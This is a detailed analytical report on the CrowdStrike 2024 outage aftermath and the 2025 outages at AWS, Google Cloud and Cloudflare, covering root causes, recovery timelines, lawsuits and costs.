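The missing check in the interpreter is the hardest of these to excuse. Checking that a position lies inside a list before reading from it is a routine precaution, especially in kernel code, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. With the check, the faulty rule would not have worked, but the computers would have kept running.

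Checking the number of inputs protects against this mistake and similar ones. Running each new rule file in the real interpreter protects more broadly, because it can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. CrowdStrike released the July instances relying on the March test, the validator's approval and the earlier successful releases. Apparently nobody first loaded the finished file onto a Windows test machine, which would have crashed at the next named-pipe event.

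CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and its release process. An independent review confirmed that attackers couldn't exploit the bug, which let the sensor read the wrong memory but not write to it.

Under the new rollout process, a Template Instance must pass a canary test before it moves to wider rings of computers. CrowdStrike waits after each step and reverses the release if data from the sensors show crashes, slow machines or a jump in false alarms. The root cause analysis doesn't give the size of the rings or the length of the waits, so outsiders can't tell how many computers a similar fault would reach today.

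A computer in a restart loop may not stay up long enough to send any data, so CrowdStrike has to treat a sensor that stops reporting as a warning. Any machines that crash in the first ring will still need repair, possibly by hand.

Customers can now choose where and when to install new rules, and can subscribe to notes describing them. A hospital could install new rules immediately on its office computers and a day later on the machines in its operating theatres. Those machines would then go a day longer without protection against the newest attacks. Waiting also helps only if other customers install the rules first and discover any faults.

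### Speed and kernel access

As security companies usually do, CrowdStrike defends fast updates by arguing that attackers change their methods quickly. This is a good argument when criminals are already using a new technique.

But the July update was not especially urgent. CrowdStrike said it was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and the company had added no rules of this type since 24 April, 86 days earlier. An hour's delay to try the update on a few thousand machines would have done little harm, and this fault would probably have appeared within minutes. Other faults take longer to appear, so this case doesn't show how long CrowdStrike should test an urgent rule before releasing it widely.

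Security software benefits from running in the kernel, where a driver can see when any program starts or any file changes, and can block a malicious program before it does damage. It can also start before most malware. A security program that runs as an ordinary application, in "user mode", starts later and relies on Windows for information about system activity. CrowdStrike says it moves functions into user mode as Windows makes this possible, but in August 2024 it thought that significant work remained before a robust security product could work without a kernel driver.

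Critics can accept all of this and still object to CrowdStrike interpreting rules in the kernel. A driver could collect events there and pass them to a user-mode program that interprets the rules. If a bad rule crashed that program, the computer would keep running, though with weaker protection until the program restarted. This design would add some delay, which matters if the sensor has to stop an action before it completes.

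CrowdStrike stresses that its rule files, called Channel Files, are configuration data, not code or a driver. Watkiss, of the rival security company Sophos, inaccurately described the July release as a kernel-driver update. But the distinction does little to excuse CrowdStrike, because Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of the Windows sensor only with the Channel Files that exist at the time. CrowdStrike could then send new files to the certified driver for months, and any of them could cause the driver to run code in a way the tests never covered.

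Microsoft has responded with changes to Windows and new conditions for security vendors. After a one-day meeting with vendors at its headquarters, it promised ways for their products to work outside the kernel, according to SecurityWeek's *Post-CrowdStrike Fallout*. Microsoft had limited freedom to impose this because partners and regulators pressed it not to act alone, according to techyes' *Microsoft windows security kernel access features crowdstrike*. They presumably did so in part because Microsoft sells security software itself and could gain an advantage by shutting competitors out.

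In June 2025 Microsoft announced that a private preview of the new system would begin in July for selected vendors. The system would let security products monitor Windows from user mode through a new interface, which Petri expected to arrive in Windows 11 25H2. The Stack, a technology news site, lists CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix, Trend Micro and WithSecure as members of the wider effort. According to Techzine, Microsoft planned to start with antivirus and similar products and leave anti-cheating software for computer games until later.

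In mid-2025, Microsoft's plan to block virus scanners from kernel access was in private preview. The preview let vendors build and test new products, but it didn't remove existing drivers from customers' computers. BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* asked in its headline whether the announcement was a marketing gag.

The new conditions for vendors may do more good in the short run. SecurityWeek reported that members of Microsoft's programme for antivirus companies must now release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results. This would also help with faults in user-mode products, because a security program that crashes on every computer at once is a serious problem even if Windows keeps running.

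Microsoft also addressed the manual repairs with Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators send a fix to computers that can't start, according to techyes' *Microsoft windows resiliency initiative crowdstrike incident* (2024). In an outage like the one in July 2024, this could save technicians from visiting each machine if the computers can still reach a network.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, and CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day. Delta's claims include gross negligence, breach of contract and computer trespass. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's allegations that CrowdStrike released the update without "minimal testing" and without staged deployments.

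CrowdStrike's own findings support Delta's complaint about staging. Delta's complaint about testing is overstated, since CrowdStrike had stress-tested the Template Type and run the file through its validator. Delta would have a stronger case if it said that CrowdStrike never tried out the finished file.

The trespass claim depends on whether Delta agreed to the update. CrowdStrike argues that its subscription contract allowed it to access and update Delta's computers. ch-aviation, an aviation news service, reports that the court still let the claim proceed, partly because Delta alleged, and still has to prove, that CrowdStrike had secretly changed how it delivered updates in order to avoid regulators' scrutiny.

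Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on 16 May 2025 that Delta could pursue much of its case, including the claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Accounts of the rest of the ruling conflict. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she rejected the fraud, product-liability and deceptive-practices claims, while ch-aviation reports that the suit will proceed except for two claims that Delta withdrew. CrowdStrike's quarterly report confirms only that the judge partly granted and partly denied its request for dismissal.

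The ruling is weak evidence about who is right. According to Transportation Today, a Georgia court can dismiss a complaint at this stage only if it is certain that no claim could succeed.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say Delta recovered slowly because its computer systems were outdated and it had refused offers of help. The same faulty file led to more than four times as many cancellations at Delta as at United, which gives this explanation some support. However, the two airlines may have used CrowdStrike on different systems, and it matters a great deal whether those included the software for assigning crews. CrowdStrike's file caused the crashes, but weaknesses at Delta could have extended the disruption from a weekend to five days.

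The US Department of Transportation also investigated Delta but had closed the case by June 2026. It concluded that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage, which doesn't explain why the airline took so long to recover.

Delta might recover only part of its losses even if it wins. Transportation Today suggests that its contract with CrowdStrike could cap the damages. A commentator in Security Management, a trade magazine, pointed out that most cybersecurity vendors' contracts have such limits, which can leave a customer that wins with little money and a larger legal bill.

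The Delta case had not reached trial by June 2026. CrowdStrike's report, filed around then, describes it as still in discovery, when each side obtains documents and testimony from the other.

Federal courts have sided with CrowdStrike in other suits. A judge dismissed a shareholder claim that the company had misled investors about its testing, finding no proof of intent to defraud. A federal court also dismissed a proposed class action by airline passengers, and an appeals court upheld that dismissal on 20 May 2026. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a passenger asked the US Supreme Court in September to hear his proposed class action against CrowdStrike. His petition concerns how far the federal Airline Deregulation Act limits such claims.

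## Amazon Web Services, October 2025: DNS automation deletes its own record

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began when programs that routinely update DNS records removed every address for DynamoDB, AWS's database service, in northern Virginia, and then couldn't put them back. Unlike CrowdStrike's outage, which began with a new file the company had decided to release, this one began without a new release. Customers could not connect to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and other services that rely on it took until the next afternoon to recover.

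AWS divides its cloud into regions so that a failure in one should not affect the others. Each region contains several availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and networks. The northern Virginia region, us-east-1, is the largest.

The main source is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), published three days after the outage. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the fault in more detail at AWS's re:Invent conference. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains a machine-made transcript of the talk. Both accounts come from AWS itself. AWS gives times in Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia.

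### One Planner and three Enactors

To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in DNS and receives the address of a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region. AWS keeps changing which ones DNS returns, and how often it returns each one, because it adds servers, replaces old ones and routes traffic away from problems. Automation makes nearly all of these changes.

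A program called the Planner decides what the records should contain. It examines the load balancers and the traffic, then writes a text file called a plan. For each endpoint, which is a name that customers connect to, the plan lists the load balancers and gives each one a weight. A load balancer with a weight of 2 receives twice as many new connections as one with a weight of 1. DynamoDB has several endpoints, including separate ones for the older and newer types of internet address.

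Programs called Enactors carry out the plans in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work in different availability zones so that updates continue if a zone fails. For each plan, an Enactor builds a complete new set of records, then changes one record at the top to point to the new set. It can reverse the change by pointing that record back to the old set. Old sets pile up, so each Enactor also runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just installed.

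An Enactor must take a lock before it updates an endpoint, so that no two Enactors update the same endpoint at once. If another Enactor has the lock, the first one waits and tries again. Howard said that other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB. His team might need the Enactors to repair DynamoDB itself, so it stores the locks in Route 53 instead, as text records with the holder's name and an expiry time.

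### How plan 110 replaced plan 145

The outage came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous processes happen to act. All the numbers in the example below are made up, as is its rule that the clean-up deletes any plan more than 20 versions older than the newest. Howard made up the plan numbers 110 and 145 for his talk.

| Step | Action | Plan in use at the main endpoint |
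|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the last plan applied, and starts updating the endpoints one by one. | 109 |
| 2 | A keeps finding endpoints locked and has to wait. The Planner writes plans 111 to 145, and the other Enactors install newer plans. | 144 |
| 3 | Enactor B installs plan 145 at every endpoint. | 145 |
| 4 | B starts its clean-up, which will delete every plan below 125. | 145 |
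| 5 | A finally gets the lock for the main endpoint and installs plan 110. | 110 |
| 6 | B's clean-up deletes plan 110. | None |

A checked the age of its plan only once, at the start. The result was correct then but out of date by step 5, a type of fault that also appears in other outages. If A had compared 110 with 145 just before installing its plan, it would have stopped. The lock did not prevent this because it only makes the Enactors take turns.

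The engineers hadn't expected an Enactor to install a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it. They had considered that an Enactor might install an old plan over a newer one, but this seemed harmless because an older plan still points to load balancers, most of which probably still work, and another Enactor soon installs a current plan. Deleting old plans is also harmless if nothing uses them.

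In the software newsletter article *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely complained that AWS hadn't explained why one Enactor was so slow. Howard attributed the delay mostly to bad luck. His team expected the three Enactors to win the locks about equally often, but one lost many times in a row and fell further behind with each wait. If each Enactor had an equal and independent chance every time, any particular one would have about a 1.7% chance of losing ten attempts in a row. The real odds are unknown, but the system runs constantly in every region, so a long losing streak has many chances to occur.

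Even then, the outage could have been short, because each Enactor keeps checking for new plans and one of them should soon have installed a plan with correct addresses. A recovery feature prevented this. Whenever an Enactor changes the main record, it also sets a rollback record to the previous plan, so that engineers can return to it quickly. Route 53 accepts both changes or neither. After the deletion there was no previous plan, and the code couldn't handle an empty rollback record. The rollback update failed, so Route 53 rejected the new plan along with it. All three Enactors ran the same code and got stuck in the same way.

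The Surfing Complexity blog post *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that AWS had added every mechanism involved to improve reliability: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. The combination was hard to foresee, but two of the individual weaknesses were more ordinary. A clean-up program should check whether a record is in use before deleting it, and rollback code should allow for a missing previous version.

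### Three hours without DynamoDB

The main record became empty at 11:48 PM on 19 October. DNS servers then returned an empty list of addresses rather than an error, so neither customers nor AWS's own services could open new connections to DynamoDB in the region.

The responsible team received hundreds of alarms, and engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. By 12:38 AM they had identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source of the outage. The plans had long random identifiers instead of numbers, so tired engineers working at night couldn't easily tell which plan was newer.

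Many of the engineers' repair tools relied on a working Enactor. The engineers had practised for cases in which the automation stalled, but they hadn't planned for the Enactor to fail. They first applied temporary fixes that let some internal services reconnect, and by 1:15 AM they had repaired the most important tools. By 2:25 AM they had restored all the DNS records.

Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes. Resolvers store empty answers as well as real addresses, and some slightly delayed the recovery by returning the empty answer until it expired. Expiry times also affected the 2021 Facebook outage, where short ones spread the failure within minutes.

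Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, put the first phase at about 2 hours and 36 minutes in *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025). AWS's times give 2 hours and 37 minutes from the deletion to the repair. Parametrix also describes EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, as largely unavailable in this phase, but AWS says that virtual machines already running stayed healthy. Both descriptions could be accurate from a customer's point of view, because an online shop with a healthy virtual machine can still be down if it can't reach its database.

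### Congestive collapse in EC2

EC2 still had problems after Amazon repaired DynamoDB. Existing virtual machines kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones, which many businesses do automatically when their traffic rises.

EC2 runs its virtual machines on physical servers that AWS calls droplets. A system called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) holds a lease on each server, a temporary registration that it must renew by checking the server's state every few minutes. EC2 won't place a new virtual machine on a server without a current lease. The checks rely on DynamoDB, so they began failing at 11:48 PM, and the leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours.

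At 2:25 AM DWFM began to re-establish leases across the region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before DWFM could finish them, and it then queued new ones. DWFM stayed busy but made no progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

A simple model gives the condition. Suppose Q lease attempts are waiting, DWFM can process r of them per second, and each attempt expires after T seconds. A new attempt at the back of the queue waits about Q / r seconds, so it fails if

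Q / r > T, or equivalently Q > r × T.

AWS hasn't published the real values, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose 90,000 servers need leases, DWFM can process 100 attempts per second, and attempts expire after 300 seconds. DWFM can then handle a queue of at most 100 × 300 = 30,000 attempts. It completes the first 30,000 in time, but the other 60,000 expire, and it puts 60,000 new attempts behind them. If it still has to work through the expired attempts, that takes another 600 seconds, and by then the new ones have expired too. Each round of retries makes the queue longer, so the system can't recover by running for longer.

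The model also suggests that, because leases expired gradually, repairing the database within half an hour might have left a queue short enough for DWFM to clear on its own.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation and apparently no equivalent of Facebook's storm drills for DWFM. Its engineers proceeded carefully to avoid making it worse. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting selected DWFM machines. The restarts emptied the queues, which reduced Q, and the limit kept the queues from refilling. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease.

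An older AWS system had a similar structure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts in the US-East Region*, about a September 2015 outage, describes storage servers that had to check in with a central service regularly and after any network disruption. That design can also cause a rush of requests when a network comes back.

### The backlog and the load balancers

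At 5:28 AM customers could again start some virtual machines, but AWS still rejected many requests because of its limits. Network Manager, the system that sends new machines the network settings they need, now had to process the changes that had built up while DWFM was stuck. By 6:21 AM it was sending settings late, so new machines started but couldn't communicate. Delivery times returned to normal at 10:36 AM. AWS began relaxing its limits at 11:23 AM, and EC2 was fully working at 1:50 PM.

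Parametrix measured 7.5 hours of trouble starting new machines. For 3 hours and 15 minutes of that time, three of the region's six availability zones had serious problems and the other three had only minor ones. This difference between zones, which AWS's report doesn't show, helps explain why some customers recovered early in the morning while others in the same region did not.

The late network settings also disrupted health checks for Network Load Balancer, which distributes traffic for many AWS customers. The health-check system put new virtual machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Checks on these machines could fail even when the load balancer and the customer's servers were working. Checks passed as more settings arrived, then failed again elsewhere, so the system repeatedly removed equipment from DNS and put it back.

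The repeated changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic response designed to take an availability zone's capacity out of service when the whole zone fails. The remaining capacity was sometimes too small for a customer's traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and at 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic response, which brought the healthy equipment back into service. They re-enabled it at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

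A safeguard meant for local failures had taken working equipment out of service in many places at once, as had happened with Facebook's DNS servers in 2021.

The load-balancer problems then affected other services. From 7:04 AM, the failed checks caused AWS to shut down virtual machines used by Lambda, its service for running short programs, when it couldn't easily start replacements. Amazon Connect, which runs call centres, also had a second round of failures, and people who rang its customers heard busy tones or silence.

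AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM on 20 October, about 14 and a half hours after it began, but some customers of Redshift, its data-analysis service, waited longer. Redshift automatically replaces machines whose login credentials have expired. It couldn't get new machines during the outage, so groups of Redshift machines were stuck partway through the replacement. Engineers restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on 21 October.

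### Why customers outside Virginia had trouble

Companies that kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in several regions could still use the copies outside Virginia, although updates to and from Virginia arrived late. The separation between regions largely worked for those tables, but it worked less well for logging in.

AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) controls who may do what in a customer's account. AWS's technical document *Global services* describes one IAM control plane in us-east-1 (Virginia) for AWS's ordinary commercial regions and a separate data plane in each region. The control plane handles changes, such as a new password or permission, while the data plane checks each request against existing permissions. If us-east-1 fails, a customer in Frankfurt may be unable to create a new user, but existing users should be able to keep working.

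Redshift didn't follow this design. It called an IAM function in Virginia to look up a user's groups, whatever region the customer was in. An analyst in Frankfurt therefore couldn't use IAM credentials to query a working Redshift system in Frankfurt between 11:47 PM and 1:20 AM. People who used Redshift's own local accounts were unaffected. AWS calls the dependence a defect. AWS's *Appendix A* lists nearly all public IAM functions as part of the control plane, so Redshift was apparently using the part of IAM that AWS advises customers not to depend on during a failure.

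Customers in other regions also had trouble signing in to the AWS console, the website where they manage their systems. Until 1:25 AM, they got errors if they used an account's root credential, its master login, or a company login that went through AWS's general sign-in address. Their services could keep running, but those affected couldn't use the console to adjust them or move work elsewhere.

AWS Support Center, where customers ask for help, also failed, but in a different way. It switched to another region as designed. It was also designed to bypass the system that supplies account information if that system didn't respond. Instead, the system returned invalid data, which didn't trigger the bypass, and Support Center blocked legitimate users until 2:40 AM.

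Many other dependencies were in customers' own systems or their suppliers'. Gergely lists a British tax portal, a service that companies use to publish outage notices, and internet-connected mattresses. A company in London can keep all its servers in Europe and still depend on us-east-1 in Virginia through a supplier. Gergely says companies choose us-east-1 partly for its low prices and large capacity. Even customers who understand the risk may therefore have good reasons to stay.

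The region has a long record of major failures. Of the 18 post-event summaries AWS lists from April 2011 to October 2025, 11 have northern Virginia or US East in their titles, including the four most recent. This doesn't establish that the region's equipment is less reliable, because a larger region has more equipment that can fail and its failures affect more customers.

Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, warned against overreacting. He put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the year before 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in that year and 22 hours over the five, so this outage would account for most of the five-year total. Many businesses could reasonably decide that a second region costs more than an outage like this, though a hospital or payment company might not. An average over several years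 also doesn't show the damage from having all the downtime on one day.

### What it cost

Parametrix estimated losses of $500 million to $650 million for US companies. The most severe phase came overnight in the United States, which reduced the damage there. Transport, trading and logistics companies did worse in the second phase, when they couldn't add computing capacity for their busy mornings.

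CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, preliminarily estimated insured losses alone at $38 million to $581 million and thought the lower end more likely. It estimated that the outage had affected nearly 70,000 organisations, including more than 2,000 large ones. Insured losses are usually much smaller than total losses because policies often pay only after an outage has lasted eight hours or more, and many also cap the payment, as Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD outages* explains. Both estimates come from insurance-industry companies, and neither is an audit of actual losses.

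The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour* reported a design agency's much larger hourly estimate, that Amazon itself may have lost about $72.8 million. This is harder to believe, because over the full 14 and a half hours the loss would exceed $1 billion, more than Parametrix's estimate for all US companies together. The agency presumably counted every delayed sale as lost and assumed the worst conditions throughout.

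Parametrix had estimated US losses from the CrowdStrike outage at more than $5 billion, according to Actuarial Review. That is roughly eight to ten times the estimate for the AWS outage. One likely reason is that AWS's engineers, unlike CrowdStrike's, could make the repairs centrally.

### Switching the automation back on

AWS used the same DNS automation in every region, so the race condition could have occurred in any of them. Its engineers finished disabling the automation worldwide at 5:38 AM on 20 October, almost six hours after the failure began. They could do so safely because existing DNS records keep working when the Planner and Enactors stop. AWS temporarily lost the ability to add DynamoDB capacity automatically, but it plans capacity weeks or months ahead.

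According to Kazuya's transcript, engineers had fixed the fault and checked the fix by 22 October, installed it in a first region by 24 October, and switched the DNS automation back on in all regions by 28 October. InfoQ's later article still described the fault as unfixed, apparently based on AWS's original report.

To check the fix, the team built a formal model, a mathematical description of a system that lets a program examine every possible order of events. An ordinary test might run a million times without producing the sequence that caused the outage. The model showed that the original design was correct and that later changes to the code had introduced the race condition. A model made only at the design stage would not have revealed the race condition, as Surfing Complexity notes, so engineers need to keep comparing the model with the code as it changes.

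Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, helped with that comparison and found differences that had led to the fault, but it also reported some that were only deliberate simplifications in the model. When engineers asked it to find the start of the failure in the logs, it picked an error at 6:49:33 UTC, which was an effect of the failure that had begun at 6:48. Howard still found it useful because it narrowed the search and didn't get tired. People reviewed its findings before acting on them, unlike in some of Amazon's other incidents with AI tools.

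AWS promised further changes in its report. It would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which addresses the harmful removals on 20 October. It would also add tests of how DWFM recovers from a large failure, and limit incoming work according to the length of the queue in the systems that distribute EC2's network settings. In the inequality above, this last change keeps Q below the level at which work starts to expire.

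AWS is dividing DynamoDB into cells, separate copies that each serve some of the customers in a region, and giving each cell its own DNS automation. The same fault would then affect one cell instead of the whole region. The work is slow because customers have to update their software to use the new DNS names.

Howard's team also considered sending routine changes through a slower path, but he left the choice open. Most new plans came from capacity changes or traffic adjustments that could have been applied over hours, and he said the race condition would never have appeared with fewer plans. Only emergencies, such as moving traffic out of a failing zone, need an immediate update. But engineers would rarely use a separate emergency path, and might discover during an outage that it no longer worked.

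AWS also made its customers less dependent on Virginia in one respect. AWS's *Amazon Route 53 announces accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* (26 November 2025) introduced an option that aims to let customers resume changing their public DNS records within 60 minutes if the region fails. Customers have to switch it on, and it doesn't cover private records, according to AWS's *Enabling accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records*. The option wouldn't have prevented the October outage, in which Route 53 worked normally. AWS's list of planned changes includes none specific to console sign-in or to Redshift's use of IAM in Virginia, although the company said it would look for further ways to avoid a similar event.

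## Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 2025: faulty data files copied worldwide

The AWS outage began when two programs acted in an unlucky order. In three other outages in 2025, at Google Cloud on 12 June and at Cloudflare on 18 November and 5 December, the automation correctly copied new data to machines around the world within seconds, but the programs that read the data couldn't process it. In each case, as with CrowdStrike's rule file, the data triggered a latent defect in code already running.

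### Google Cloud: a policy with blank fields

Before Google Cloud handles a request, such as a shop's website asking to store a photograph, a Google system called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and hasn't used up its quota, the amount of a service it may use. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page published by the Google Cloud customer Ventrata, reprints Google's full incident report on how this check failed everywhere at once.

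Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a database in that region, which should keep a failure local. But Google manages quotas globally, so it copied every policy change to all the regional databases within seconds.

On 29 May 2025 Google added code for new quota checks. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a particular kind of policy change triggered it. No such change occurred during the rollout, so the fault went undetected in every region.

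Two weeks later, at about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Service Control read the blank fields in region after region, tried to use an empty memory address, and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. Unlike CrowdStrike's interpreter, Google's new code apparently did not check for an empty address before using it.

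Google says a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging. A feature flag is a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own. Google's claim is probably too confident, because the new code might have handled a correctly completed policy without trouble, and Google could then have switched the code on everywhere before the first blank field arrived.

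It is unclear whether a person or a program left the fields blank. Google first blamed an "invalid automated quota update", in a statement quoted by Fierce Network's *GCP and key internet services went down* (2025). Google didn't call the update automated in its final report, and one of its first steps after the outage was to freeze manual policy changes.

### The red button and the rush to restart

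Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code included a "red button", a switch that turned off the new checks. The engineers had it ready about 25 minutes into the outage and finished rolling it out to every region about 15 minutes later. The faulty policy had reached every region in seconds.

Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read from. The standard protection is randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay. If 1,000 programs restart at the same moment, spreading their requests randomly over a minute reduces the load on the database from 1,000 requests at once to about 17 per second. Service Control had no proper backoff, so engineers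 limited the restarts by hand and sent some of the traffic to other databases.

Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) collects Google's status updates, which put the main outage at three hours, from 10:49 AM to 1:49 PM. All regions except Iowa had recovered by 12:48 PM. According to Google's final report, Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Counting that time from the start of the outage fits Google's timeline better than adding it to the first 40 minutes, as ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* does, which would put the recovery after 2 PM, later than Google's end time. A few products took much longer, including Vertex AI, Google's service for running AI models, which didn't fully recover until 6:18 PM.

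Google listed more than 80 affected products, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Meet. Virtual machines that were already running stayed up. SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted parts of Cloudflare.

Preparing for a local failure did little to help customers. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had spread its service over three availability zones, but its *Incident Review* reports that all three failed in the same way, leaving nowhere to send the traffic. GitLab's staff also lost access to the handbook that explained how to escalate an emergency and struggled to remember the steps. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had disabled its status page.

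### What Google promised, and an outage in 2026

Google said it would copy global data in steps, with time to detect problems, even where the business wanted the data everywhere at once. It also promised that Service Control would "fail open", meaning that it would let requests through if one of its checks broke. Failing open is an easy choice for quota checks, since at worst some customers exceed their allowance for an hour, but it would be dangerous for permission checks because a broken one could admit an intruder. Service Control handles both, and Google's report doesn't specify which checks will fail open.

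On 27 February 2026 Google had another outage from a configuration change, this time in a safety filter that all its Gemini AI models use. Customers got errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes in several US regions and through the service's global address, according to Google Cloud (2026). Monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they rolled the change back. The outage was far narrower than the one in June 2025. Google then promised to add mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts, which suggests that at least one important service could still receive a new configuration without them eight months after the June outage.

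### Cloudflare, 18 November: a permission change doubles a file

About 20% of websites use Cloudflare, according to a W3Techs figure in Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). A visitor's request goes first to a Cloudflare server, where a program called a proxy applies the website's security rules and then returns a stored copy of the page or fetches it from the site.

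One of the proxy's modules, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to have come from a program rather than a person. The model reads a file of "features", the traits on which it bases the score. Cloudflare built a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so the model could keep up with attackers.

Cloudflare (2025) published its account on the day of the failure. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed permissions in the database system that produced the file. The system spreads each table over many machines. Programs normally read the whole table through a database called "default", while the pieces are in another called "r0". Programs could already use r0, but it didn't appear when they listed the available tables and columns. The change made it appear, so that engineers could set limits for each user more precisely.

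The program that built the feature file queried a table's columns by table name, without specifying the database. This had always worked because only one database was visible. Once the r0 copies were visible too, the query returned their columns as well. For a table with columns A and B, it would return A, B, A, B.

To save time, the proxy reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features. Cloudflare normally used about 60, so the limit looked generous. The bad file had more than 200. (Cloudflare's numbers don't quite fit together. It says the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled.)

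Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2, and the file broke them in different ways. FL2 correctly produced an error because the file was too big, but the next instruction stopped the program instead of handling the error, so visitors to sites on FL2 got an error page. FL kept running but couldn't generate bot scores correctly and gave every request a zero. Sites on FL with rules to block bots therefore blocked many real people, while those that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

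### Why it looked like an attack

Cloudflare was updating the database machines gradually. Every five minutes, the query ran on one part of the database, and it produced a bad file only if that part had received the new permissions. If a quarter of the machines had them, about one file in four would be bad. The network would fail, recover with the next good file, and fail again. Internal faults don't usually repair themselves like this, so the pattern looked more like an attacker stopping and starting.

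A gradual rollout normally offers protection, but this one covered only the database. The database's output went to every proxy at once, so updating the database slowly mainly made the fault harder to recognise.

Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts elsewhere so that it will survive an outage, also went down by coincidence. This led some engineers to think that an attacker was targeting both systems. In the incident chat, staff worried that the Aisuru attacks, a recent series that had flooded Cloudflare with very large amounts of traffic, had resumed.

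The first alarms were also misleading. They showed errors in Workers KV, a data store that many other Cloudflare services use, so engineers spent the first hour and a half trying to repair it. At 13:05 they made Workers KV and Access, Cloudflare's login service, bypass the new proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37, after about two hours of diagnosis, they were confident that the bot file was responsible. They stopped production of new files at 14:24 and had an older, good file on every server by 14:30.

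Customers could do little to work around the outage. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard, where they change their settings, used a Cloudflare tool called Turnstile to keep out bots. Turnstile was down, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't get in. After the repair, so many tried to log in at once that the dashboard slowed down again from 14:40 to 15:30.

Published figures for the length of the outage range from about two hours to almost six because they measure different things.

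| What the figure covers | Start and end (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Core traffic, from the start given in the text of Cloudflare's account | 11:20 to 14:30 | 3 h 10 min |
| Core traffic, from the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline | 11:28 to 14:30 | 3 h 2 min |
| All Cloudflare services, from the earlier start | 11:20 to 17:06 | 5 h 46 min |
| "Significant failures", in Cloudflare's December repair plan | Not stated | About 2 h 10 min |

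The three-hour figures are the most useful for knowing when websites worked again. Cloudflare hasn't defined the shortest figure. The interval from 11:28 to 13:37 is 2 hours and 9 minutes, but 13:37 is when engineers settled on the cause, not when traffic recovered. The shortest figure may also leave out periods when the network briefly worked.

Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. It disrupted X, Substack and Canva, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). It also disrupted Downdetector, which people use to check whether sites are down.

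### Cloudflare, 5 December: switching off a test tool

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was hurrying to protect its customers from a serious, newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The proxy holds the content of each incoming request in memory while it checks for attacks. Engineers wanted to raise the limit on this content from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte so that attackers couldn't hide harmful content beyond the inspected part.

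Cloudflare released this change gradually. During the rollout, it noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. No customer traffic depended on the tool, so the company turned it off using a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds. Cloudflare was already reviewing that system because of the November outage, according to its account of the second outage (Cloudflare, 2025).

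The testing tool used a rule with the action "execute", which makes the proxy run another set of rules and record the results. Engineers disabled the rule with a killswitch, an emergency control for troublesome rules. They followed the written procedure and had used the killswitch many times before, but never on an "execute" rule. The proxy correctly skipped the rule, so there were no results. Because the rule's action was "execute", later code still tried to read the results and failed.

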